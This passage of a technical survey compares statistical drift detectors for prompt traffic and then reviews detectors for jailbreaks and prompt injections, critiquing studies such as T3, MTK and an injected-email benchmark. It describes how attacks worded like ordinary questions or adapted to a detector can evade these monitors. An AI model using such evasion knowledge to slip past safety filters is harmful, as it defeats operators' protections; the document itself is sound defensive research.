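The tests used ImageNet and CIFAR images, not text. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the simple trace averaged an AUROC of 0.90 over four OOD collections, below the energy score's 0.92. The additive version reached 0.936, about the same as the 0.938 of ViM, an existing method that also adds feature and output signals. The Fisher trace helps explain why such scores work, but it was not the best detector by itself.

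The formula also applies to a language model's next-token predictions, with the final hidden state as $f$. However, many language models rescale that state to a nearly fixed length before predicting the next token. The feature term would then vary little, and the score would mostly measure uncertainty.

Two related scores use curvature. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measures curvature with respect to the features instead of the weights, and reports substantially larger values for OOD data. Its theoretical argument assumes simple clusters and shifts that rotate the data. *SCOPED* (2025), a method for diffusion models with tests on vision tasks, differentiates the log-density with respect to the input and divides the squared gradient by the curvature. These two quantities have the same average on in-distribution data. For a normal distribution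 centered at zero with $d$ coordinates and standard deviation $\sigma$, the ratio is $\lVert x\rVert^2/(d\sigma^2)$, which is usually close to 1. Adapting the method to prompts would require working with embeddings instead of tokens.

### The cost for each prompt

A gradient score such as the layer-by-layer method requires a backward pass, which works back through the network to find how each parameter affects the log-likelihood. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass over the same tokens. A backward pass over the prompt would add less than a fifth to the total computation for a 20-token question with a 200-token answer, but would roughly triple it for a long document with a one-word answer.

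Computing gradients also takes a lot of memory. A model with 8 billion parameters has a gradient of 8 billion numbers, or 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The monitor needs only the norm for each layer, so it can discard each layer's gradient after measuring it, but it still has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass. Standard training software also sums the gradients of all the prompts in a batch, so getting a separate norm for each prompt requires either separate passes or special code.

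*Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2026) gives a random estimate of the Fisher matrix for classifiers that takes one backward pass per batch. This could suit a monitor that tracks the average over a batch, but it would not identify an unusual prompt within the batch.

The scores that use only outputs take less compute. In *Rainproof*, computing the Rényi distance to uniform took about 2 milliseconds, and finding the nearest reference answer took about 90 milliseconds. The last-layer trace also needs no backward pass, because the forward pass computes both the features and the probabilities.

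Access to the model may be a bigger constraint than computation. Gradient scores require the model's weights, which an operator who uses a model through an online service doesn't have. The next-token scores require the probability of every token. A service that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens omits those of the unlikely ones, which were especially useful for the Rényi detector.

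## Transport distances against standard tests on batches

A transport distance is worth using in a batch monitor only if it detects shifts that a standard test misses, or detects shifts sooner. A fair comparison gives both detectors the same samples in the same representation and sets them to the same false positive rate. If the rates differ, the detector with the looser threshold will look more sensitive. Suppose one detector flags 85% of shifted batches and 10% of normal ones, while another flags 80% and 1%. Tightening the first detector's threshold until it flags only 1% of normal batches would also lower its detection rate, possibly below the second's 80%.

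### Images and documents

In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues compared KS tests on single coordinates, MMD and a classifier two-sample test, all at the 5% level, but they did not include a transport distance. They made ten kinds of shift in two image collections, handwritten digits and small color photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing some images of one class.

The KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction, which surprised the researchers. With 1,000 new images, the best version of the KS tests detected 70% of the shifts, using class probabilities from an image classifier. The best version of MMD detected 61%, but MMD detected only 50% when it used those same probabilities. The choice of representation mattered at least as much as the choice of test. When only 10% of the images had changed, roughly the share of traffic that changed during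 the recall at the online shop, the KS tests detected 54% of the shifts and MMD detected 44%. The classifier two-sample test needed more data, detecting 21% of the shifts with 100 images, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000.

The study also shows that false positive rates are hard to measure on real data, because data assumed to be normal can contain a real shift that nobody knew about. The digit collection comes with a standard split into training and test images, which researchers usually treat as random. The tests correctly flagged a shift between the two sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open.

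The ranking was different on text. In 2021 experiments on embeddings of two document collections, MMD and another test of whole vectors detected drift better than KS tests on single coordinates. The detectors also worked better on smaller embeddings. In Sodar and Sekseria's sports-news experiment, the shifts were too large to show a difference between the two methods on BERT embeddings.

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) propose a newer standard test in *ASK-NN*. It pools the two samples and counts how many reference points have another reference point as a nearest neighbor. They derive the exact mean and variance of this count under random relabeling, so an analyst can approximate the p-value without shuffling the labels. The test was competitive with kernel and graph-based tests on simulated data, on machine-written text, and on hidden states used to detect false statements by language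 models.

A change in a small topic would barely affect such a count. With 1,000 prompts in each sample and one neighbor per prompt, the expected count is about 500 if nothing has changed. If legal questions form a separate cluster, the recall raises the expected count only to about 519, an increase that chance could easily produce.

### Sliced Wasserstein on a retailer's data

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison between a transport distance and standard tests. It used a table of about 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Each row had ten numbers describing a collection of products, such as how similar its images were to those of a given product, and a yes-or-no label that the researchers constructed. To simulate drift, they changed some of the labels after a known point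 and left the other columns unchanged. They changed 5% to 10% of all labels in four strong scenarios and less than 0.6% in four weak ones.

They cut the table into 50 consecutive batches of about 2.75 million rows and compared each batch with the same 100,000 reference rows. Exact MMD would have needed far too many pairwise comparisons, so they used random Fourier features, which replace each row $x$ with $D$ numbers:

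$$z_j(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(\omega_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad j=1,\dots,D$$

where the frequencies $\omega_j$ and offsets $b_j$ are random. The dot product of $z(x)$ and $z(y)$ approximates the Gaussian kernel, so the squared MMD is approximately the squared distance between the two samples' average feature vectors:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\lVert \bar z_{\text{ref}}-\bar z_{\text{cur}}\rVert^2$$

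With $D=200$, each batch reduces to 200 averages, and computation grows only linearly with the number of rows. The results, averaged over the strong scenarios, were as follows.

| | MMD with random features | Sliced Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true amount of drift | 0.940 | 0.819 |
| Share of drifted batches flagged | 80.4% | 82.7% |
| Share of undrifted batches flagged | 3.2% | about 10% |
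| Threshold | From batches before the drift | Fixed at 0.05 |

Pullu and colleagues calibrated the threshold for MMD but kept the software's default for the sliced distance. They set the MMD threshold by taking the 99th percentile of the 29 values before the drift in one scenario and rounding it up. A higher threshold would have lowered the sliced distance's false positive rate, and perhaps its detection rate too, so the reported rates don't show which method would detect drift better at equal false positive rates.

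The gap in false positives also rests on very few batches. In the sudden-drift scenario, MMD flagged one of the 29 undrifted batches and the sliced distance flagged three. The researchers had also used these 29 batches to set MMD's threshold, and all the scenarios start from the same table, so averaging over them adds little independent evidence. MMD's one false alarm came from an unusual batch, and it counted as false only because the researchers had not introduced the difference themselves. The batch's product collections were 19% larger on average than the reference, and its similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower.

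Correlation with the true amount of drift is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold. MMD had the higher correlation in all four strong scenarios, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped. The sliced distance used only 25 random directions, and more might have reduced its noise. Both methods failed in the weak scenarios. MMD flagged no drifted batches, and the sliced distance flagged 10% to 17% of them, not much more than its usual false alarm rate.

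A fixed threshold can perform even worse on other data. On pairs of image samples with no shift, the sliced distance had a false positive rate between 50% and 100% at the same threshold of 0.05, while MMD with a permutation test stayed close to the intended 5%. The difference comes from calibration, since a permutation test would also have controlled the sliced distance's false positives.

The remaining methods flagged nearly every batch, with or without drift. The KS tests failed because identification numbers in some columns always differed between the reference rows and the stream. This produced a gap of about 0.20 between the cumulative curves, compared with only 0.06 from the drift in the label. An operator who adds customer numbers or timestamps to prompt embeddings could have the same problem. Exact MMD, run on samples of 3,000 rows, flagged 98% of the undrifted batches. Pullu and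 colleagues suspect that re-estimating the bandwidth for each batch was part of the cause. The calibration may also have contributed, because a permutation test responds to any difference, including a permanent one between the reference table and the stream, whereas a threshold based on earlier batches from the same stream allows for it.

In another experiment, on simulated data streams, only the relation between the features and a label changed. Sliced Wasserstein and both versions of MMD detected the change in all five families of streams, while KS tests on single columns missed it in two. This experiment counted only detections, so a perfect score is weak evidence for sliced Wasserstein, whose threshold produces so many false alarms elsewhere.

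The sliced distance took about 5.5 seconds per batch, and MMD with random features took about 2.7 seconds. Exact MMD took 36 seconds, even though its samples were much smaller.

### Search queries and the documents they search

*VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for software that searches large collections of embeddings. In eight of its datasets, the queries have a different distribution from the items being searched. Jääsaari and colleagues measured each of these shifts with MMD, the Fréchet distance and the sliced Wasserstein distance. For comparison, they also measured the distance between two samples of the items.

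Only one of the eight consists of ordinary text queries and documents. The queries are mostly short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and the documents are longer passages.

| HotpotQA | Documents against documents | Documents against queries |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.0022 | 0.2084 |
| Fréchet | 0.0380 | 0.5322 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.0004 | 0.0176 |

All three measures rose sharply on this dataset and the other seven. Part of the difference for HotpotQA may come from length and from the instruction template that the embedding model adds to queries but not to documents.

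The increases are about 95-fold for MMD, 14-fold for Fréchet and 44-fold for sliced Wasserstein, but they can't be used to rank the measures by sensitivity. Sensitivity depends on how much each measure varies between normal samples, which can't be estimated from a single baseline value. The benchmark also has no alarm threshold, and these shifts are large enough that any reasonable test should detect them.

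The measures differed more on which shift was largest. The MUVERA dataset ranked first by Fréchet distance but sixth by MMD. Scale is a likely reason, because MUVERA's vectors are not normalized to length 1. Multiplying every vector by ten also multiplies the Fréchet and sliced Wasserstein distances by ten, but MMD stays the same if its bandwidths are adjusted to the data. Differences in scale could also mislead an operator who compares distances across encoders.

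### Prompts sent to safety classifiers

The best calibrated evidence on actual prompts comes only from standard tests. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored four models that estimate how likely a prompt is to be harmful. Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections, which included paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore) and real jailbreaks. A KS test compared the latest 100 or 200 harm scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Leong set the alarm threshold from the largest KS values in 50 streams without a shift.

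All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the shift began, and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the unshifted streams raised a false alarm, depending on the classifier.

Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless, so a working classifier's scores should change a lot. Even so, detecting paraphrased requests took 28 prompts with one classifier and 86 with another. Monitoring harm scores would also probably miss the shift caused by the recall, since the new legal questions are harmless.

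Smaller changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation with one classifier, the KS test detected 80% of shifts only when about 20% of the stream was shifted. CUSUM, a standard method that accumulates small deviations from the normal level, could detect a shift in 4% of the stream, although it took about 930 prompts. When 12% of the stream was shifted, CUSUM detected every shift, after 88 prompts on average, while the KS test detected 55%. But Leong's results for CUSUM on more varied harmless traffic were inconsistent. In one run it raised a false alarm on every stream, and in another its false alarm rate barely changed.

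The KS test also performed poorly on varied traffic. The test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A shop that calibrates its monitor only on product questions could see a similar increase once customers start asking for gift messages.

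Leong then applied MMD to the classifiers' embeddings. It detected the shift in all 120 streams at the first window tested, with false positive rates from 0% to 10%, each estimated from only 30 windows. This does not show that MMD is faster than KS, because the MMD test used only windows filled entirely with shifted prompts, while the KS test ran on windows that mixed old and new ones.

A test can also look better because it had more reference data. An earlier version of the study reported that a betting test, which accumulates evidence like the running product in *SCOPE*, was better than KS at detecting partial shifts. When 30% of the stream had shifted, the betting test detected the shift in all 10 streams and KS in 4. But the betting test had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. When Leong gave both tests 500, KS also detected the shift in all 10 streams and needed 72 prompts on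 average, compared with 123 for the betting test. Leong withdrew the original claim.

### Choosing the bandwidth for MMD

A comparison can also underrate MMD if its bandwidth is wrong. In the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/(2h^2)}$, the bandwidth $h$ is a distance. Suppose two legal questions are typically 0.3 apart, and a legal question is 0.98 from an ordinary one. If $h$ is 0.98, close to the median distance between prompts, the kernel similarity is 0.95 between two legal questions and 0.61 between a legal question and an ordinary one. If $h$ is 0.3, the similarities are 0.61 and 0.005, which separates the legal questions much better. If $h$ is 0.05, both are practically zero, and MMD no longer reflects that the legal questions form a group.

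Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, measured this effect on embeddings of newsgroup posts, in windows of 200. Kaleche made the embeddings in a window less diverse, then transformed them to restore their original mean and covariance exactly. MMD had an AUROC of 0.60 when its bandwidth was the median distance, and 1.00 when its bandwidth was a quarter of the median or less.

The Fréchet distance and the Fisher-Rao distance between fitted normal distributions would both miss this change. Two simple statistics that need no bandwidth detected it. They were kurtosis, which measures how heavy the data's tails are, and a KS test on the points' Mahalanobis distances from their mean. Kaleche set each threshold so that 1% of 2,000 normal windows would raise an alarm. Kurtosis, the KS test and MMD with a suitable bandwidth detected all 200 altered windows, taking 0.04, 0.15 and 1.01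 milliseconds per window, respectively.

Kaleche derives a rule for the bandwidth from what the paper calls a scale law. The law applies to tests that compare moments, which are averages of polynomials in the coordinates. The mean has degree 1, the covariance has degree 2 and kurtosis has degree 4. Suppose a change consists of a feature of radius $\varepsilon$ that holds a share $f$ of the data, such as a small cluster or hole, in data scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A polynomial test that can establish whether the feature is there needs a degree of at least

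$$N \ge \frac{\log(1/f)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The bound holds because a low-degree polynomial cannot have a sharp peak. At degree $N$, its values inside the feature can be at most about $e^{2N\varepsilon}$ times its values elsewhere. For a share $f$ of the data to stand out against the rest, the values inside must be about $1/f$ times those elsewhere. Requiring $e^{2N\varepsilon}\ge 1/f$ and taking logarithms gives the bound.

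For a feature that contains 10% of the data, the bound is degree 4 if the radius is 0.3 and degree 24 if it is 0.05. Halving the share to 5% at the smaller radius raises the bound only to degree 30. The bound therefore depends much more on the feature's radius than on its share of the data.

The law is only a lower bound, so a test that meets it can still fail. Kaleche constructs a ring that has the same mean, covariance and fourth-degree moments as a filled disk. The bound for its hole is about 4, yet a test of degree 4 cannot distinguish the ring from the disk. The law also doesn't rule out detecting a change through its side effects. For example, the recall moves the average embedding, which a test of degree 1 could detect. The law covers only polynomial tests, so it doesn't apply to MMD with a Gaussian kernel or to the Wasserstein distance.

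In Kaleche's calculations, the functions that came closest to the bound were bell-shaped bumps about as wide as the feature. MMD with a Gaussian kernel compares averages of such bumps, which suggests choosing a bandwidth close to the size of the change. To test this rule, Kaleche replaced a small share of each window with a tight cluster of known radius and tried 24 bandwidths. Over 26 runs, the best bandwidth was typically 1.12 times the radius, and the ratio was between 1.01 and 1.52 in half of the runs. A few runs had ratios as high as 4, because a bandwidth close to the median distance worked about as well in those runs.

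Matching the bandwidth also made MMD harder to evade. When an adversary altered the data to keep several simpler statistics normal, those statistics missed the change but MMD still detected it.

The operator rarely knows the size of the next shift. Kaleche estimated it by comparing how many close neighbors points have in normal and altered windows. The estimates were 1.6 to 3.0 times too large, so Kaleche halved them, and the resulting bandwidths gave an AUROC of about 0.95 in the two settings tested. A simpler approach is to compute MMD at several bandwidths, such as the median distance and a half, a quarter and an eighth of it. The monitor can express each result in units of its normal variation and use the largest. As with WiRED, the threshold has to come from normal batches that went through the same steps.

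### A Wasserstein distance between topological summaries

In *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, Yang reports a case in which a Wasserstein distance beat MMD on text embeddings. Yang used persistent homology, a method from topology, to summarize the shape of the embeddings, and the distance compared these summaries rather than the embeddings themselves.

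The simplest such summary lists the distances at which separate groups of points join as the distance allowed between neighbors grows. Three points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line join at distances of 1 and 4. If the last point moves to 7, they join at 1 and 6. The Wasserstein distance between the summaries is computed by matching the two lists, and here it equals 2, the change in the larger number. If all three points instead move 100 to the right, the summary stays the same, so the distance between summaries is zero, while the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the two sets of points is 100.

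Yang compared eight topological features with six standard methods on two datasets and two embedding models. When the drift rearranged the embeddings without moving their center, the distance between summaries had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD, the best standard method. Standard methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed, which is the case closest to the recall. Every method had only moderate power to detect changes of style.

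Kaleche's results are a reason for caution about the difference between 0.858 and 0.782, since changing the bandwidth alone moved MMD's AUROC from 0.60 to 1.00 on one kind of shift. Topological methods were also sensitive to their settings, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99 on the same shift depending on how the summary was reduced to a single number. They also took more than 100 times as long as kurtosis.

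### The missing comparison on real prompts

No published study appears to compare a transport distance between prompt embeddings with standard tests on real prompts at equal false positive rates. Each of the main studies lacks at least one part of that comparison.

| Study | Data | Transport distance tested | Control of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Images | None | Tests at the 5% level |
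| Pullu and colleagues | Retail data | Sliced Wasserstein | Calibrated threshold for MMD, fixed threshold for the sliced distance |
| Jääsaari and colleagues | Text, images and internal model vectors | Fréchet and sliced Wasserstein | No alarm threshold |
| Leong | Prompts to safety classifiers | None | Thresholds from harmless streams |
| Kaleche | Newsgroup posts and news articles | None between embeddings | Thresholds from normal windows |
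| Yang | Text embeddings | Only between topological summaries | AUROC |

MMD did better than transport distances in Viehmann's tests, but those tests used photographs. The comparison of SOL with MAUVE used generated text. Levit and colleagues monitor prompts to a product with hundreds of millions of users and calibrate their score by permutation, but they compare structured descriptions of the prompts instead of embeddings.

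The evidence so far gives no reason to expect a transport distance to detect an ordinary change of topic better than a well-tuned MMD. It doesn't show that transport is worse on prompts either, because the studies that favor MMD used photographs or retail data.

An operator can run the missing comparison on the shop's own traffic by drawing many batches of normal prompts and setting each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of them. A separate set of normal batches is then used to check whether that rate holds. Both sets need far more than the 29 batches in the Trendyol study. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1% would flag none of 29 batches about three times out of four, and so would appear to make no false positives. With 1,000 batches, it would flag about 10, give or take three. However, batches drawn from a small pool share many prompts, so they provide less evidence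 than the same number of independent batches.

The operator can then add legal questions to normal batches, raising their share from 2% to 5%, 8% and 12%, and run every detector on the same batches. The comparison between two detectors depends on the batches that only one of them flags. Suppose that out of 200 shifted batches, the sliced distance and MMD both flag 150, the sliced distance alone flags 12 and MMD alone flags 8. If the two were equally good, each of the 20 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either detector, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. This result would give no reason to prefer either detector for its detection rate.

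## Scoring single prompts and catching attacks

A batch test can show that traffic has changed, but a security team has to decide whether to block each prompt. The team wants to stop jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email).

Attacks are usually rare. Suppose 100,000 prompts reach the online shop and only 1 in 1,000 is an attack. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

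$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks, $t$ is the share of attacks caught and $f$ is the false positive rate. Catching every attack would raise the share of correct alarms only to 9%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. On a test set in which half the prompts are attacks, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms, so precision on a balanced test set says little about precision in use.

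### The usual ways to score a prompt

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest reference prompt, which is also the partial transport distance for a single prompt. Density estimation instead fits a probability distribution to the reference embeddings and flags prompts in regions of low probability. The Mahalanobis distance does this with a single normal distribution.

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts poorly. The version in *SALLIE* (2026) averages the negative log-probability that GPT-2 assigns to each token. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the average is 2.3 and the perplexity is $e^{2.3}$, or 10. Unlike all of these methods, a trained classifier learns from labeled examples of both attacks and harmless prompts.

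### The argument that attacks are unusual

A classifier trained on known attacks can miss new ones. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) propose modeling acceptable prompts instead and flagging whatever differs from them. They argue that acceptable prompts occupy a fairly concentrated region of the embedding space, and that attacks fall outside it because they must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses.

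This works as a filter only if attacks really are unusual and harmless users seldom send anything unusual. The detector, called T3, provides some evidence on both conditions. It embeds each prompt with three sentence encoders and computes four features for each encoder. Two of them use a ball around every reference prompt that just reaches its $k$th nearest neighbor in the reference sample:

- Precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside any of these balls and 0 otherwise.
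- Density is the number of these balls that contain the new prompt, divided by $k$ times the number of reference prompts.

The other two use a ball around the new prompt that reaches its $k$th nearest neighbor among the other new prompts:

- Recall is the share of reference prompts inside this ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the ball contains any reference prompt and 0 otherwise.

T3 then fits a density model to the resulting 12 numbers, using only safe prompts. The model is either a mixture of normal distributions or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the safe data. T3's features are closer to the neighbor counts in tests such as *ASK-NN* than to transport distances or Fisher quantities, neither of which it uses.

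For the attack tests, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. The table gives AUROCs for separating six sets of harmful prompts from held-out safe ones. PolyGuard is a trained safety classifier.

| Harmful prompts | Nearest neighbor | Mahalanobis | T3 with one-class SVM | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
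| BeaverTails | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| HarmBench | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

On five of the six sets, the Mahalanobis distance usually ranked the harmful prompts as more normal than the safe ones, and the nearest-neighbor distance did so on four. Ganguly and colleagues blame the methods rather than the idea that harmful prompts are unusual, and T3's much better scores on AdvBench and JailbreakBench support that view. But PolyGuard beat T3 on the other four sets. T3 did better on toxic and hateful text, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.99 on six benchmarks.

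The paper defines FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts, but its reported values seem to be the share of attacks that T3 missed when it accepted 95% of safe prompts. In one test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the reported value is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of safe prompts. The values for other benchmarks also fit the number of harmful prompts. If so, the false positive rate was 5% throughout, which is too high when attacks are rare.

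T3's score for a prompt also depends on the other new prompts. On four benchmarks, the reported FPR@95 was between 21% and 35% with only precision and density, which do not use the other new prompts, and below 2% with all four features. The improvement may partly reflect how many harmful prompts the tests contained. When there are hundreds of attacks, an attack's nearest new neighbors are often other attacks, so its ball is small and contains no reference prompts. A lone attack in a large sample of ordinary traffic has only ordinary prompts around it. If the new and reference samples are similar in size, its ball reaches about as far as the nearest reference prompts, and its recall and coverage look normal.

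### Attacks worded like ordinary questions

The 46 attacks came from HILL, a set of harmful requests that read like a student's questions. Ganguly and colleagues used them to answer the objection that an attacker can imitate ordinary text. T3 separated the attacks from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers suggest that harmful intent still leaves unusual patterns in the wording. However, the safe prompts were general instructions from the Dolly collection, with no matching set of harmless student questions. T3 may therefore have detected the style rather than the intent.

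T3 failed when safe and harmful texts were very similar. On hh-rlhf, a collection of paired answers in which people chose the one they preferred, T3 and every other method had an AUROC of about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues argue that the preferred answers contained a lot of toxic text, so the detector had learned to treat it as normal. They conclude that the safe examples need careful selection and suggest passing borderline cases to a method that reasons about intent.

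Attackers can also adapt to a detector. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that under adaptive attacks, jailbreaks and harmless prompts become effectively inseparable in the hidden states of any single layer. The paper's detector, MTK, therefore tracks how a prompt's nearest harmless neighbors change rank from layer to layer. A batch test might detect a run of such attacks, as Kaleche's MMD test did when an adversary kept simpler statistics normal, but it would not identify which prompts to block.

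### Harmless prompts that are unusual

T3's results are less informative about how it treats harmless but unfamiliar prompts. It had AUROCs above 0.99 for harmful prompts about code and human resources, but the safe prompts came from the general collections. A detector that flagged every question about human resources, harmful or not, could have scored just as well. Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis monitor made this kind of error when it flagged nearly all safe conversations in Swahili.

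Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that safety filters tend to reject. The AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the classifier Llama Guard 3. But they had trained T3 on 3,500 safe prompts from the same benchmark. The result shows that T3 can learn from similar examples to accept borderline prompts. That is useful to an operator who has such examples, but the test didn't measure how T3 would treat the shop's first legal questions.

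AP-OOD, the detector by Hofmann and colleagues, demonstrates how unusual harmless text can look. It replaces the plain average of a text's token vectors $z_1,\dots,z_S$ with averages that give some tokens more weight. For each learned direction $w_j$, it computes

$$p_j=\sum_s a_s\,(w_j\cdot z_s),\qquad a_s=\frac{e^{\beta\, w_j\cdot z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta\, w_j\cdot z_r}}$$

The method also computes $\tilde p_j$ in the same way as $p_j$, but from all tokens in the reference texts. The squared distance is $\sum_j(p_j-\tilde p_j)^2$. Training chooses directions that keep this distance small for reference texts, with a penalty that prevents the directions from shrinking to zero.

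Suppose each normal text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while an odd text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The plain average of the tokens is (0, 0) for both kinds of text. With $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, the first token of a normal text gets a weight of 0.98, so $p=1.93$. The odd text has $p=0$, so its squared distance from the reference is about 3.7.

AP-OOD reduces to the Mahalanobis distance on averaged vectors, a special case of the Fisher-Rao distance, when $\beta=0$ and there are as many directions as coordinates. That connection doesn't hold when $\beta$ is positive, and AP-OOD doesn't use transport. Igeood and *Rainproof* use Fisher-Rao distances, but their main tests covered images, translation and dialogue rather than attacks.

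Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model trained to summarize BBC articles. The unusual inputs were articles from other news publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. At a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, AP-OOD accepted an average of 4.7% of the unusual inputs. The average was 27.8% for Deep SVDD (which trains a network to map normal data close to one point), 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance, 60.6% for the nearest-neighbor distance and 63.2% for the perplexity of the model's summaries.

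None of these texts was an attack. AP-OOD flagged 87% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are ordinary journalism. Those flags are useful for a summarizer that handles such articles badly, but in an attack filter they would all be false alarms. If harmless users often send something new, improving an OOD detector can therefore make it a worse attack detector. Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models for future work, partly because the normal data are so broad that unusual inputs are hard to define and find.

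### Comparing a text with a clean version of itself

A detector can avoid asking whether a text is unusual by comparing it with a version that contains no injected instructions. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, measure the difference between a text $x$ and its clean version $x'$ by the cosine of their embeddings:

$$\text{drift}(x,x')=1-\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x')}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(x')\rVert}$$

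Drift is neither a transport distance between samples nor a Fisher quantity. If the embeddings have length 1, the Wasserstein distance between the two points is $\sqrt{2\cdot\text{drift}}$, but with one point on each side there is only one way to match them.

The data were emails that people wrote to attack an AI email assistant in a public challenge. GPT-3.5 wrote the clean versions. Sekar and colleagues then fine-tuned four encoders to separate pairs of clean texts from pairs with one injected text, so the method is "zero-shot" only after this training. They set the threshold by fitting two normal distributions to the drift scores, capping the estimated false positive rate at 3% and aiming to flag about half of all pairs.

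The test set had 51,603 pairs, half of which contained an injected email. Accuracy was 90.8% with Sentence-BERT and between 95.3% and 95.6% with encoders based on Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2. The study compares its scores with scores other researchers reported for other classifiers, which is weaker evidence than comparing the classifiers on the same emails.

The reported error rates are also inconsistent. With equal numbers of clean and injected pairs, the false positive rate must equal 1 plus the share of injected pairs caught, minus twice the accuracy.

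| Encoder | Accuracy | Injected pairs caught | Reported false positive rate | Rate implied by the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.75% | 81.78% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 | 95.32% | 94.75% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral | 95.55% | 94.45% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2 | 95.46% | 94.52% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

The reported precision agrees with the implied rates. For the Mistral encoder, 96.6% of alarms were correct on this balanced test set. At the implied rate, fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct if 1 email in 1,000 contained an injection. The method for setting the threshold would also need to change, because so few injections would hardly form a second group of scores, and a target of flagging half the traffic would make no sense.

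The encoders may also have learned partly to tell human writing from AI writing, because people wrote the injected emails and Sekar and colleagues generated the clean pairs with an AI model. In deployment, the operator would need a clean version of every incoming email, and having a language model write one would remove much of the speed advantage. Sekar and colleagues recommend the method as a first line of defense. They acknowledge that attackers may learn to evade it, and plan to test it on material other than emails.

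### Comparing a prompt with known attacks

*Trust the Typical* avoids harmful training examples, but they can help separate novelty from harm. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) finds that detectors trained only on harmless inputs tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless ones for attacks. It proposes subtracting two distances:

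$$s(x)=D_{\text{harmless}}(x)-D_{\text{harmful}}(x)$$

The score is the input's distance to the nearest group of harmless examples minus its distance to the nearest group of attacks, so a high score suggests an attack. One version uses Mahalanobis distances and another uses nearest neighbors. The score approximates the logarithm of how many times more probable the input is among attacks than among harmless inputs.

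Suppose the custody question to the shop lies 9 units from the nearest harmless group and 10 from the nearest harmful one. A detector that uses only harmless data would flag it for its distance of 9, but its contrastive score is 9 − 10 = −1, so it could pass. An attack 5 units from harmless prompts and 2 from known attacks scores 5 − 2 = 3. But a new attack unlike any known one may also get a low score.

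The choice of reference prompts can greatly affect which attacks a detector catches. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, which compares prompts with 800 harmless and 800 harmful references. With Llama 3 as the model, MTK caught 0.2% of one family of attacks. After they replaced 200 of the harmful references with examples resembling that family, it caught all the attacks in the family, but its average detection rate for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. With Mistral, the same change lowered the detection rate for the target family from 44% to 32% and the average for the others from 47% to 10%.

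### False alarms on real traffic

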